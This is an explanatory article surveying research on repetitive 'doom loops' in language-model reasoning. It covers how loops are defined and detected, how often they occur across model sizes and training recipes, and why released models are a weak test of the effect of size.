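# Repetitive loops in the reasoning of small and large language models

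## What a reasoning loop is and how it is counted

A reasoning loop is a stretch of text in which a language model, while working through a problem in writing, keeps repeating the same words or idea without getting closer to an answer. Some loops end after a few sentences, but others run until the model reaches the maximum length its operator has set, and the user gets no answer. Developers call this a doom loop. In several model families, the small models loop more often than the large ones, which raises the question of whether small models have learned to reason or only to imitate reasoning. The answer depends partly on what counts as a loop, and researchers count loops in quite different ways.

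### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the training text becomes more probable. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, so a "1.5B" model has about 1.5 billion.

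The rule for picking the next token matters a great deal for loops. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The alternative is to draw at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

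Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a model repeats a passage for as long as the most probable continuation of that passage is the passage itself. At a higher temperature, the model sometimes picks a less likely token, which may break the repetition.

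A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to write long traces, often thousands of tokens, with checks, second attempts and changes of approach. The two main training methods are reinforcement learning and distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them (in mathematics, usually by whether the final answer is right), and training makes the model more likely to write text like the high-scoring attempts. In distillation, a teacher, usually a stronger model, writes the traces, and a student model learns to predict them token by token. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B is a student of QwQ-32B, which is about twenty times its size.

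Language models were already repeating themselves before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) write 5,000 continuations of web pages, each at most 200 tokens long. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of them ended in a repeated phrase, compared with 0.28% of human text. Sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities cut the figure to 0.22%, but the text became incoherent. They also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, later found a strong correlation between this failure and repetition in the training data. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, report that the problem eased as models grew and as developers improved the example requests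 and answers they trained on. It still occurs in recent models, even without reasoning. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations with its reasoning mode switched off, and it looped in 7 of 8 attempts. Severe looping returned with reasoning models, and it now wastes more tokens because, as *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out, a loop uses up whatever remains of the output budget. That budget was up to 200 tokens for GPT-2 in the 2019 study and up to 30,000 for the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested.

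### One loop, and the types it contains

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a US high-school contest. In Problem I-7 of 2025, the letters A to L are paired at random, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. Pipis and colleagues gave the problem to OpenThinker3-1.5B with greedy decoding.

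The model starts well. It restates the problem and correctly writes down the number of ways to form the pairs, 12!/(2⁶ × 6!), which is 10,395. Then it turns to the words and notes that each one consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. It notes this again with an example, objects ("Wait, no, actually"), settles the objection, and carries on settling it in slightly different words for a long paragraph. It gets out by observing that the last word is the largest one, and restates that several times too. Finally it takes up the pairs that contain G, which is the right place to look, and within a few lines it is back at the sorted pair. From there the trace reads "the word is the same as the pair sorted", or a close variant, over and over, and never gets out. The step that would open up the problem does not appear: no two of the letters H to L may share a pair, because their word would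 come after any word with G in it. (The teacher, QwQ-32B, goes on from the same point without looping.)

In the middle of this trace, the model repeats the same idea in different words, which is a semantic loop. At the end it repeats the same words, which is a verbatim loop. Loops usually seem to develop in this order. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) grouped the sentences in looping traces by the model's internal state as it wrote them, and found that the traces began to cycle among the same groups before any sentence repeated word for word.

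Duan and colleagues also distinguish loops by content. A statement loop repeats sentences of reasoning, as in the I-7 trace, and occurred mainly in reasoning models. A numerical loop repeats digits or calculations, and occurred in models of every kind. Numerical loops are hard to define because a correct long division can also produce recurring digits. The researchers therefore count one only when the repeated digits run past 500 tokens, since no problem in their test set requires more than 500 digits.

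Some loops fit neither the verbatim nor the semantic type neatly. When the small Gemma model listed constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct, but every entry from 48 to 88 read "Volans". The numbering kept rising, so no two lines were identical. Lazaridis and colleagues call this a soft loop. Their larger Gemma models, with more room to write, could spend thousands of tokens doubting and rephrasing a single episode title of the television series *The Wire*. They reserve the name "doom looping" for this kind of endless self-correction. Liquid AI, a developer of small models, uses "doom loop" in its July 2026 post *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* to mean a span of text that repeats until the model runs out of room. Because the usage is not settled, figures for "doom loops" from different groups may refer to different failures.

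### Backtracking, overthinking and looped transformers

Going back over earlier steps is part of competent reasoning, and the traces that reasoning models learn from are full of it. A model that writes "Wait" and then tries another method has backtracked. Liquid AI notes that such words can mark a useful change of strategy or a check, but do harm when the model is stuck and they only restart the same reasoning. The difference is whether anything new follows. On another AIME problem from 2025, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction and started again, as it should have. It then made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction, and repeated this cycle five more times before the text changed, though each restart looks reasonable when read alone.

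Overthinking differs from looping because an overthinking model does finish, even though it repeatedly checks a settled answer or tries methods it does not need. A long response is therefore not proof of a loop. Nor is a response that hits the length limit, since the model may have had more work to do than the limit allowed. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses the term "persistent looping" only when the text falls into recurring wording and also runs into the length limit. A repeated equation followed by a normal ending does not qualify. If a trace shows excessive reconsideration as well as recurring wording at the limit, it counts as a loop.

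A "looped transformer" is a network that passes its internal signal through the same layers several times before it outputs each token. The term is unrelated to reasoning loops, and a model built this way may or may not write repetitive text.

### Detectors

Nobody can read thousands of traces this long, so researchers use a program, called a detector, to find loops and report the loop rate, the share of responses it marks. Holtzman and colleagues counted a continuation as repetitive if a phrase of at least two tokens occurred three or more times at its end. That works for passages of 200 tokens. For long traces, Pipis and colleagues use a stricter rule and mark a response if any sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. Liquid AI's detector looks for a passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, which is only about a dozen words. *Rewriting or Reweighting?*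 (2026) uses an even looser rule, which requires a sequence of 10 tokens to occur three times at equal distances within 100 tokens, after an opening stretch without repetition.

Other researchers prefer a score to a verdict. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, take every run of four consecutive tokens in a trace, known as a 4-gram, and compute the share of them that repeat an earlier one:

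$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{g:\,c_g>1}(c_g-1)}{\sum_g c_g}$$

Here c_g is the number of times the 4-gram g occurs. If each word is one token, "the word is the pair" written twice contains seven 4-grams, two of which have occurred before, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. Written twenty times, the phrase scores 92/97, or 0.95. Scores in between are harder to interpret because some repetition is unavoidable in long text, as Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge, and no particular score marks the point where a loop begins. They use the score as a proxy for doom loops and average it over windows of 1,024 tokens so that long traces do not score high merely for being long. They also read high-scoring traces and confirmed that many were loops.

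How much does the choice of rule matter? Pipis and colleagues ran several rules over the same responses, all from greedy decoding on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. These are the shares that each rule marked as looping for the student and its teacher:

| Rule | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, at least 10 times | 84% | 49% |
| 10 tokens, at least 20 times | 59% | 16% |
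| 10 tokens, at least 40 times | 38% | 6% |
| 30 tokens, at least 20 times | 30% | 4% |

QwQ-32B loops in half of its responses under the loosest rule but in only 4% under the strict one. The researchers inspected responses that the loosest rule marked and the strict one did not, and nearly all were false positives, so 4% is much closer to the true rate. Written-out mathematics reuses expressions, and in one harmless case the term (33/(2√14))y kept recurring in the working.

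The loose rule also distorts the comparison between the two models. The student appears to loop less than twice as often as the teacher under the loose rule, but more than seven times as often under the strict rule. The student loops more in both cases, and modest changes to the strict rule (20 or 40 tokens instead of 30, or 30 repetitions instead of 20) change the figures by only a few points. A ranking of models under one sensible detector is therefore fairly reliable, but comparing loop rates from papers that use different detectors takes a good deal of care. Even within their own study, Pipis and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10 repetitions for models without reasoning training, because those models write shorter responses.

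A strict rule can miss some loops. A passage longer than 1,500 tokens cannot occur 20 times within 30,000 tokens, so the 30-token rule cannot catch a trace whose loop is that long. To measure such misses, Lazaridis and colleagues had people read 81 outputs without knowing what the detectors had found, and the readers judged 44 of them repetitive. Liquid AI's detector missed 18 of the 44, mostly lists that had ended up repeating one entry, and raised one false alarm. The researchers' own detector, which also looks for four consecutive lines with the same content, missed 8 and raised five false alarms. Although Liquid AI's detector seemed more cautious on these outputs, it marked 181 responses on 400 prompts for the model Qwen3.5-4B, while the researchers' detector marked only 74. Part of the reason may be that the researchers' rule for exact repetition requires the loop to be still running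 when the output ends, with a repeating unit of at most 40 tokens. The human judgments are also imperfect, since the readers at first disagreed on 12 of the 81 outputs.

A reader with written instructions can apply more judgement than a pattern-matching program. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of models compressed to two or three bits per parameter, used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reader. It labelled each incorrect response twice, independently, without knowing which model had written it. On two sets of mathematics problems, the two passes agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the researchers settled the disputed cases by reading them in full. The instructions require about eight consecutive repetitions of a unit, or about 1,000 characters of stuck text, and allow trivial changes such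 as a rising counter. They exclude a list of distinct cases that comes to an end, and the same derivation redone in different words, however unproductive. By that standard, only the last part of the I-7 trace is a loop, and the long paragraph in which the model keeps rediscovering the sorted pair does not count.

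## Loop rates in surveys of released models

The figures for OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B come from a larger survey, in which Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Each model attempted every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 7,200 responses per model. The researchers did not use a repetition penalty, a common setting that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text.

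Four of the nine models come from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on traces from its large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two more are the OpenThinker3 students, and a seventh is their teacher, QwQ-32B. The last two are Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, both 14B, which learned from traces by OpenAI's o3-mini. These are the loop rates at temperature 0, under the strict 30-token rule and under a version that demands 60 occurrences instead of 20:

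| Model | At least 20 times | At least 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% | 3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

In the Qwen and OpenThinker3 groups, looping falls with each increase in model size, but a larger model can loop more than a smaller one from another group. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and the loop rates of the two 1.5B students differ by a factor of two and a half. The difference between the two training recipes therefore affects looping at least as much as a twentyfold difference in size.

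The second column suggests that loops in larger models are also less persistent. When the rule requires 60 occurrences, two fifths of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's loops no longer count, compared with about a twentieth of the 1.5B model's. The larger model may start looping later, repeat longer passages, or escape some of its loops. In any case, the gap between the two models is wider for loops that take over a response completely.

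The greedy rates are less certain than they would be with 1,200 independent responses per model. At temperature 0, a model's responses to the same problem differ only because of small numerical differences between runs, so many of the 20 attempts are near-copies. When the researchers had QwQ-32B continue one trace five times with greedy decoding, they got two distinct continuations. If the attempts were exact copies, each rate would rest on 60 problems, and a rate near 40% would have a standard error of about six points. The drops from 76% to 49% and from 30% to 10% are too large to attribute to chance. The drops from 49% to 37% and from 10% to 4% are less certain, and the second amounts to about four problems.

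Pipis and colleagues repeated part of the survey outside mathematics, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They took four responses per question at three temperatures from the Qwen and OpenThinker3 groups. The smaller models again looped more, and the students looped much more than their teacher. The finding about teachers rests on a single teacher because DeepSeek-R1 was not among the nine models.

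The smaller model also loops more often under a different definition of a loop. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports the share of failed traces on AIME 2025 in which the model keeps resuming from a point it has already found to be wrong. With greedy decoding, the share was 83% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 52% for the 7B model. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the most probable tokens, the shares were 48% and 38%. The 7B model's lower shares are not simply a result of solving more problems, because the count covers only failed traces, and its failures should, if anything, be on harder problems.

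### Hard problems and easy ones

Pipis and colleagues also asked whether harder problems produce more loops. They measured each problem's difficulty for a given model by that model's accuracy on it at temperature 0.8. From each 15-problem paper they took the five problems that the model solved most often and the five that it solved least often, which gave 20 easy and 20 hard problems. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. Its overall loop rate was 30%, which implies a rate of about 26% on the middle third of problems, so looping seems to rise steadily with difficulty.

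Loop rates may fall with model size partly because a fixed set of contest problems contains fewer that are hard for a 32B model than for a 1.5B model. A fairer comparison would choose problems for each model so that all the models have about the same success rate. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that some problems are hard enough to make a model of any size loop.

Unlike the other models, the two Phi-4 models loop more on easy problems than on hard ones. When the researchers read the responses, they found that these models often solve the problem, present the answer, and then repeat sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end. A model can only get stuck this way after it has reached an answer, which happens more often on easy problems. The researchers call this explanation preliminary. They also note that Phi-4-reasoning learned from o3-mini, whereas the other students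 learned from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ. If the explanation is right, many of the loops behind Phi-4-reasoning's 43% loop rate occur because the model fails to stop after answering, and have little to do with how hard the mathematics is.

### LoopBench and the claim that size does not matter

Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between looping and either a model's scale or whether it was distilled. They attributed loops to the way models generate text rather than to limited capacity. Their evidence comes from LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks they designed to provoke loops. Three of its seven task types are arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method (a way of approximating roots by repeated correction), each to hundreds of digits. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning, and puzzles about what a group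 of logicians can deduce. GPT-5 wrote 100 tasks of each type, and the models being tested are instructed to write out every step.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of these tasks, against 7% of the AIME 2025 problems with the same settings. But at least two of the seven example tasks in the paper have no solution. One asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9), changing one coordinate by 1 at each step. Every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is forbidden, except the start and the goal. The sum must go from 0 to 36 in steps of 1, so every path crosses a forbidden point with sum 3. In the other example, sixteen logicians stand in a 4×4 grid, and each can see the other numbers in their own row and column. They learn that every row adds up to 50. Each could then find their own number at once by subtraction, but in the puzzle they all fail to do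 so for 35 rounds. A model that loops on tasks like these has failed to detect that they are impossible, which is a different failure from getting stuck on the way to a solution.

Another problem with the square-root example is that a correct answer can count as a loop. The example asks for √99980001 to 700 decimal places, and because 99980001 is 9999², the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, those zeros exceed the 500-token limit for numerical loops.

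What of the claim itself? If all twelve open reasoning models in the main table go into one calculation, it holds. The correlation between parameter count and total loop rate works out at about −0.1. For statement loops alone it is about −0.2, and with twelve models neither is distinguishable from zero. But this calculation mixes families whose rates differ greatly for reasons other than size. At 32B, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen falls into statement loops on 36.0% of tasks and Qwen3 on 4.3%. Differences that large can hide a trend within each family. Two families in the table include three sizes each (all at temperature 0.6, with a mild repetition penalty):

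| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

The total loop rate falls with size in the R1-Distill-Qwen family. In Qwen3 it stays flat because statement loops fall by more than half while numerical loops rise. Duan and colleagues also ran the open models at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0. At all three temperatures, the smallest model in each family has the most statement loops. Numerical loops rise with size in Qwen3 at every temperature, and at 1.0 they rise enough to lift the total from 10.7% at 8B to 18.9% at 32B. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, numerical loops are lowest in the 32B model at every temperature.

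The split by size is inferred from the researchers' table rather than reported by them, and it rests on only six models. Still, it suggests that the two kinds of loop depend on size in different ways. Statement loops become rarer in larger models, as loops on AIME do in the first survey. The rise in numerical loops in Qwen3 is harder to interpret. A larger model may be more likely to finish a long calculation, which gives it more chances to produce such a loop. If many of the square-root tasks resemble the example, some of those loops are correct answers.

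### Tasks that reverse the order

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, also found that smaller models fail earlier and more often, on tasks that have little to do with reasoning. Their test is also called LoopBench, but the two are unrelated. In one half of the test, the model has to extract names and facts from long, noisy news text into a rigid data format. In the other half, it reads a long story and has to draft a text, correct it, expand it and repeat. The researchers used greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. They tracked the diversity of each model's output and counted a run as failed from the point where diversity collapsed and stayed low.

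Overall, two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, looped in every run on the data-extraction prompts, and in 93.5% and 94.7% of runs, respectively, on the story prompts. A run counted as a loop if it came within 20 tokens of the token limit, at most a fifth of its tokens were distinct, and a standard compression program could shrink it to 12% of its length or less. Rates this close to 100% show little about how the models differ, so the survival curves are more useful. The story prompts also tell the model to repeat a cycle, so some of the repetition was requested.

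The study of Google's Gemma 4 models by Lazaridis and colleagues points the other way. They tested the small E2B and E4B models, the 31B model, and 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. The eight prompts ask for lists of different lengths: the noble gases, the member states of the European Union, the US presidents, the Marvel films up to 2023, the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon, and the episodes of *Firefly* (14 titles) and *The Wire* (60 titles). Each model answered each prompt eight times with its reasoning mode on and eight times with it off, at temperature 0.7 and with a limit of 1,536 tokens.

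The researchers then gave the models more room, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, on three prompts that tended to cause loops (constellations, *Firefly* and *The Wire*), with reasoning on. The last column counts the responses that did not come to an end:

| Model | Loops, reasoning on (of 64) | Loops, reasoning off (of 64) | Unfinished with more room (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 7 | 2 at most |
| E4B | 6 | 8 | 2 at most |
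| 26B-A4B | 6 | 4 | 34 |
| 31B | 13 | 1 | 32 |

With the short limit, size makes little difference. Adding both modes together, the four models looped 13, 14, 10 and 14 times out of 128. The 31B model's count of 13 may be too high, because five of those cases are constellation lists. In the longer runs, the researchers found that their detector had wrongly marked eight good constellation lists from this model as loops. The model had checked each list letter by letter and written "(none)" for several letters in a row.

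With a higher token limit, the two large models failed to finish about 70% of the time and the two small ones almost never did. Half of the 26B model's unfinished responses were repeating the same text exactly, and in the other half the model was still correcting itself when it ran out of tokens. The 31B model repeated itself in 26 unfinished responses and was still correcting itself in 6.

Lazaridis and colleagues think the large models get stuck on facts that they cannot recall precisely, but their experiments do not establish the cause. The small models finish, but their lists can be wrong. On a further set of lists with known answers, E2B supplied only about 80% of the required items. One plausible explanation is that the small models write a wrong entry and continue, while the large ones detect the error but cannot correct it. The large models do write more before they answer. On the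 further set, with reasoning on and the short limit, E2B finished 44 of 48 responses and the 31B model finished only 11.

These rates do not show how often the models loop in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that tend to cause loops. None of the four models looped on the lists of noble gases, EU states, presidents, Pokémon or Marvel films. Still, the study is a counterexample to any general rule that larger models loop less.

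### With and without reasoning training

Training a model to reason appears to raise its loop rate without changing its number of parameters, which suggests that size is not the main cause of loops. Pipis and colleagues compared reasoning models with four instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to write long traces. On the AIME problems, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, but less than the corresponding reasoning models. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Phi-4 could write at most 14,000 tokens and the Qwen mathematics model 3,000, against 30,000 for the reasoning models, so these two models had less time to start a loop. However, the 10 occurrences that count as a loop in the instruction-tuned models fit easily into 3,000 tokens, and the token limit alone seems unlikely to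 explain the rise from almost nothing in Phi-4 to 43% in Phi-4-reasoning.

LoopBench shows that reasoning training mainly adds statement loops. Numerical loops are about as common in models without this training (14% to 25% of tasks) as in those with it (9% to 30%). Statement loops occur on less than 3% of tasks in every model without reasoning training. Qwen3-8B has them on 10.4% of tasks, compared with 1.7% for the base model, which has had no training in following instructions or in reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has them on 24.6%, compared with 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

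The same shift appears when a single service can run with its thinking mode on or off. Duan and colleagues tested six such services at their default settings. Thinking raised the rate of statement loops in all six and lowered the rate of numerical loops in five. These are the rates with thinking on:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
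| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 14.0% | 1.1% | 15.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced about two statement loops in 700 tasks, and no loops of either kind on AIME 2025 or on 200 graduate-level questions from another benchmark, SuperGPQA. So written reasoning does not have to lead to loops, even on tasks that cause them in most open models. It is unclear whether size explains the low rates, since Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts and their models differ from the open ones in many other ways.

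In Gemma 4, turning on reasoning raised the number of loops in the 31B model from 1 to 13 but slightly lowered it in E2B and E4B. On reworded list prompts, including some new lists, reasoning reduced loops in E2B from 6 of 48 responses to none but increased them in the 31B model from none to 13. Reasoning seems to help a small model complete a list that it would otherwise fill with one repeated entry, and to give a large model a chance to second-guess its output.

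*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) reports a different kind of loop in two models later than Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both date from 2025. In the benchmark, a model has to travel from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. It loops if it visits any page more than once, so a single step back counts, and its text need not repeat. Gemini 3 looped in 66% of the games that the researchers inspected and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61%. On hard games, Gemini 3 looped 86% of the time and solved only 10% of the games in which it looped, but it solved every hard game in which it did not. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and solved 1% of those. This contrast is partly due to the measure, because a model that wins quickly has few chances to revisit a page. Even so, in many of these games the model plans ahead and recognises when it is stuck but still fails to change its approach,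 which resembles a semantic loop more than a verbatim one.

### Why released models are a weak test of size

Developers often change the training data, the training method, or both when they change a model's size, so comparisons of released models don't isolate the effect of size. Loop rates also depend on the tasks and sampling settings that researchers choose. Each of these factors can change loop rates as much as size does.

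Sampling settings alone make a large difference to the loop rate. Both surveys tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 49% of its responses at temperature 0 without a repetition penalty. Duan and colleagues used a mild penalty, a different detector and only the 2025 problems, and found loops in 17% of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7% at temperature 0.6. The difference between the two surveys' rates for this model is larger than the difference either survey found between it and the 32B model on AIME.

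Training data and distillation matter too. Among the three 8B reasoning models in LoopBench, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, loops on 15% of the tasks, Qwen3-8B on 29% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 41%. Duan and colleagues cite the first result as evidence that distillation does not cause loops. It is good evidence that distillation need not cause them, but it does not contradict the finding that students loop more than their teachers, because a student can loop less than other models of its size and still more than its teacher.

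QwQ-32B's 4% loop rate could be partly due to its size or its training. It is much larger than its students, and its developers also trained it with reinforcement learning, while the students only learned to predict its text. The one direct test of reinforcement learning in the surveys found almost no effect. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning after a light round of reinforcement learning, and the two loop at nearly the same rate, 45% and 43% on AIME and 42% and 41% on LoopBench. A longer round might have had a larger effect.

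Model families differ in how often they loop even when the prompt poses no problem to solve. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short openings such as "Actually," and let them write up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1.0, without the usual chat formatting. They counted an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. Overall, 6.8% of outputs were degenerate, compared with 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Size may account for part of the difference, because the models ranged from 3B to 671B parameters and these figures pool the sizes within each family. Qwen models also provide much of the evidence on size in both surveys, either as released by their developer or as the starting point for DeepSeek's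 students.

Finally, whether larger or smaller models loop more can depend on the task. On AIME, the 32B members of a family loop least. On lists of television episodes, the largest Gemma models are the ones that fail to finish. On LoopBench, the result for Qwen3 depends on whether one counts repeated sentences or repeated digits. The surveys support only the claim that, within a family of reasoning models, loops of repeated reasoning become less common as size increases on the mathematics problems and puzzles tested so far. To find out whether size itself is responsible, researchers need models that share one training recipe and differ only in their number of parameters.

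## Loop rates when only size or training length changes

A few developers have released families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Some also publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can compare the same model after different amounts of training.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared model families all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Pythia models tended to get stuck on a particular token, and this tendency held across roughly a tenfold range of sizes. At two matched sizes, three other families did not get stuck, although nearly all the models headed for the same token. Something about a family other than its training text and size must therefore affect repetition, so matching unrelated models on those two factors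 would not be enough, and a trend within one family may not hold in another.

### Small models repeat facts and larger ones invent them

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) varied size and training length in models that recall facts without writing a chain of thought. Most of their experiments use Pythia, which comes in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each. They repeated many of the tests on the OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

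To see what a model does when it runs out of knowledge, the researchers wrote 95 trivia questions with short, complete lists of answers, then asked for more answers than exist. One prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", and the model continues the numbered list under greedy decoding. The rings have only five colours, so a list of 25 must contain at least 20 wrong or repeated entries. They marked each entry as correct or wrong when it first appeared, and as a repeat every time after that.

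In one example, the prompt is to list 25 planets of the solar system. The model lists the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which are dwarf planets and asteroids. The last 12 entries only repeat Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno in varying order. After entry 25, the model starts the list again and never stops.

Ivgi and colleagues use "fallback behaviours" for the repetition and invention that models turn to when they lack the knowledge to continue correctly. Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, more wrong ones and fewer repeats. The same pattern appeared in OLMo and Llama 2, on 100 list questions based on Wikipedia, and when the prompt no longer asked for 25 entries. In that last version, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list between the smaller and the larger Pythia models, while wrong answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2, replacing about half of the lost repeats.

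A larger model knows more correct answers, which by itself leaves fewer entries to fill with repeats. To remove that advantage, the researchers replaced the subjects of the Wikipedia questions with made-up names, for example by asking for 25 manga by an artist who does not exist. No model could know a correct answer to these questions, but the share of repeats still fell with size, and the share of invented answers rose. Invented answers made up about 15% of the entries in models with fewer than one billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones.

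Longer training also reduces repetition when model size is fixed. After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself. Its later checkpoints repeated themselves less and gave more answers, both correct and wrong. Pythia-12B and two OLMo models followed the same pattern. All checkpoints of a model have the same number of parameters, so limited capacity cannot be the only reason weak models repeat themselves.

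Instruction tuning also replaced repeats with wrong answers, most clearly in OLMo and Llama 2. Llama 3 70B was an exception. After tuning, it often stopped early or changed the subject, and it gave fewer answers of every kind. A higher temperature made Pythia-12B repeat less but give more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. When the researchers told the tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them gave more wrong answers than before.

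Within one long answer, the order is reversed, with invention coming before repetition. Pythia-12B almost always began with correct entries, went on to wrong ones and ended with repeats, as in the list of planets. The order was far from random in all 14 models the researchers tested. Part of this order is inevitable, because an entry can only count as a repeat after it has appeared once, but correct entries don't have to come before wrong ones. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, Llama 3 8B moved from true statements to false ones, then restated earlier sentences in new words, and finally repeated them exactly. Duan and colleagues found the same change from semantic to verbatim repetition in chains of thought.

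The larger model may therefore loop less because it solves more problems, or because it writes something plausible but wrong and continues. A wrong answer can be worse for the user than a loop because it is harder to notice.

The Gemma 4 results of Lazaridis and colleagues fit this pattern only with reasoning off, when the largest model looped least. With reasoning on, the largest model seems to correct itself endlessly when it lacks knowledge, instead of giving a false answer.

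The study by Ivgi and colleagues cannot show how often chains of thought loop. Its tasks require a model to recall facts, whereas each step in a chain of thought depends on earlier ones, and the model may find a contradiction and go back. Its lists of 25 short entries are also far shorter than most reasoning traces. The researchers count a single repeated entry as a failure, which no loop detector would do. None of their models had been trained on long reasoning traces, a kind of training that raised loop rates in the surveys.

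### The same reasoning traces at several sizes

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, come closer to a controlled test of reasoning models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of several sizes after fine-tuning them on the same 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. In one version of the training set, the reasoning came from Google's Gemini. In another, it came from DeepSeek-R1 and was much longer. They tested the models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and used GPT-4o-mini to check the wrong answers for content repeated far more than ten times.

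Repetitive answers made up a larger share of wrong answers in smaller models, and training on the longer traces raised that share. In the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek's traces, they made up over 60% of wrong answers. One of its responses contains the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times. When the model left such a loop, it often fell back into it.

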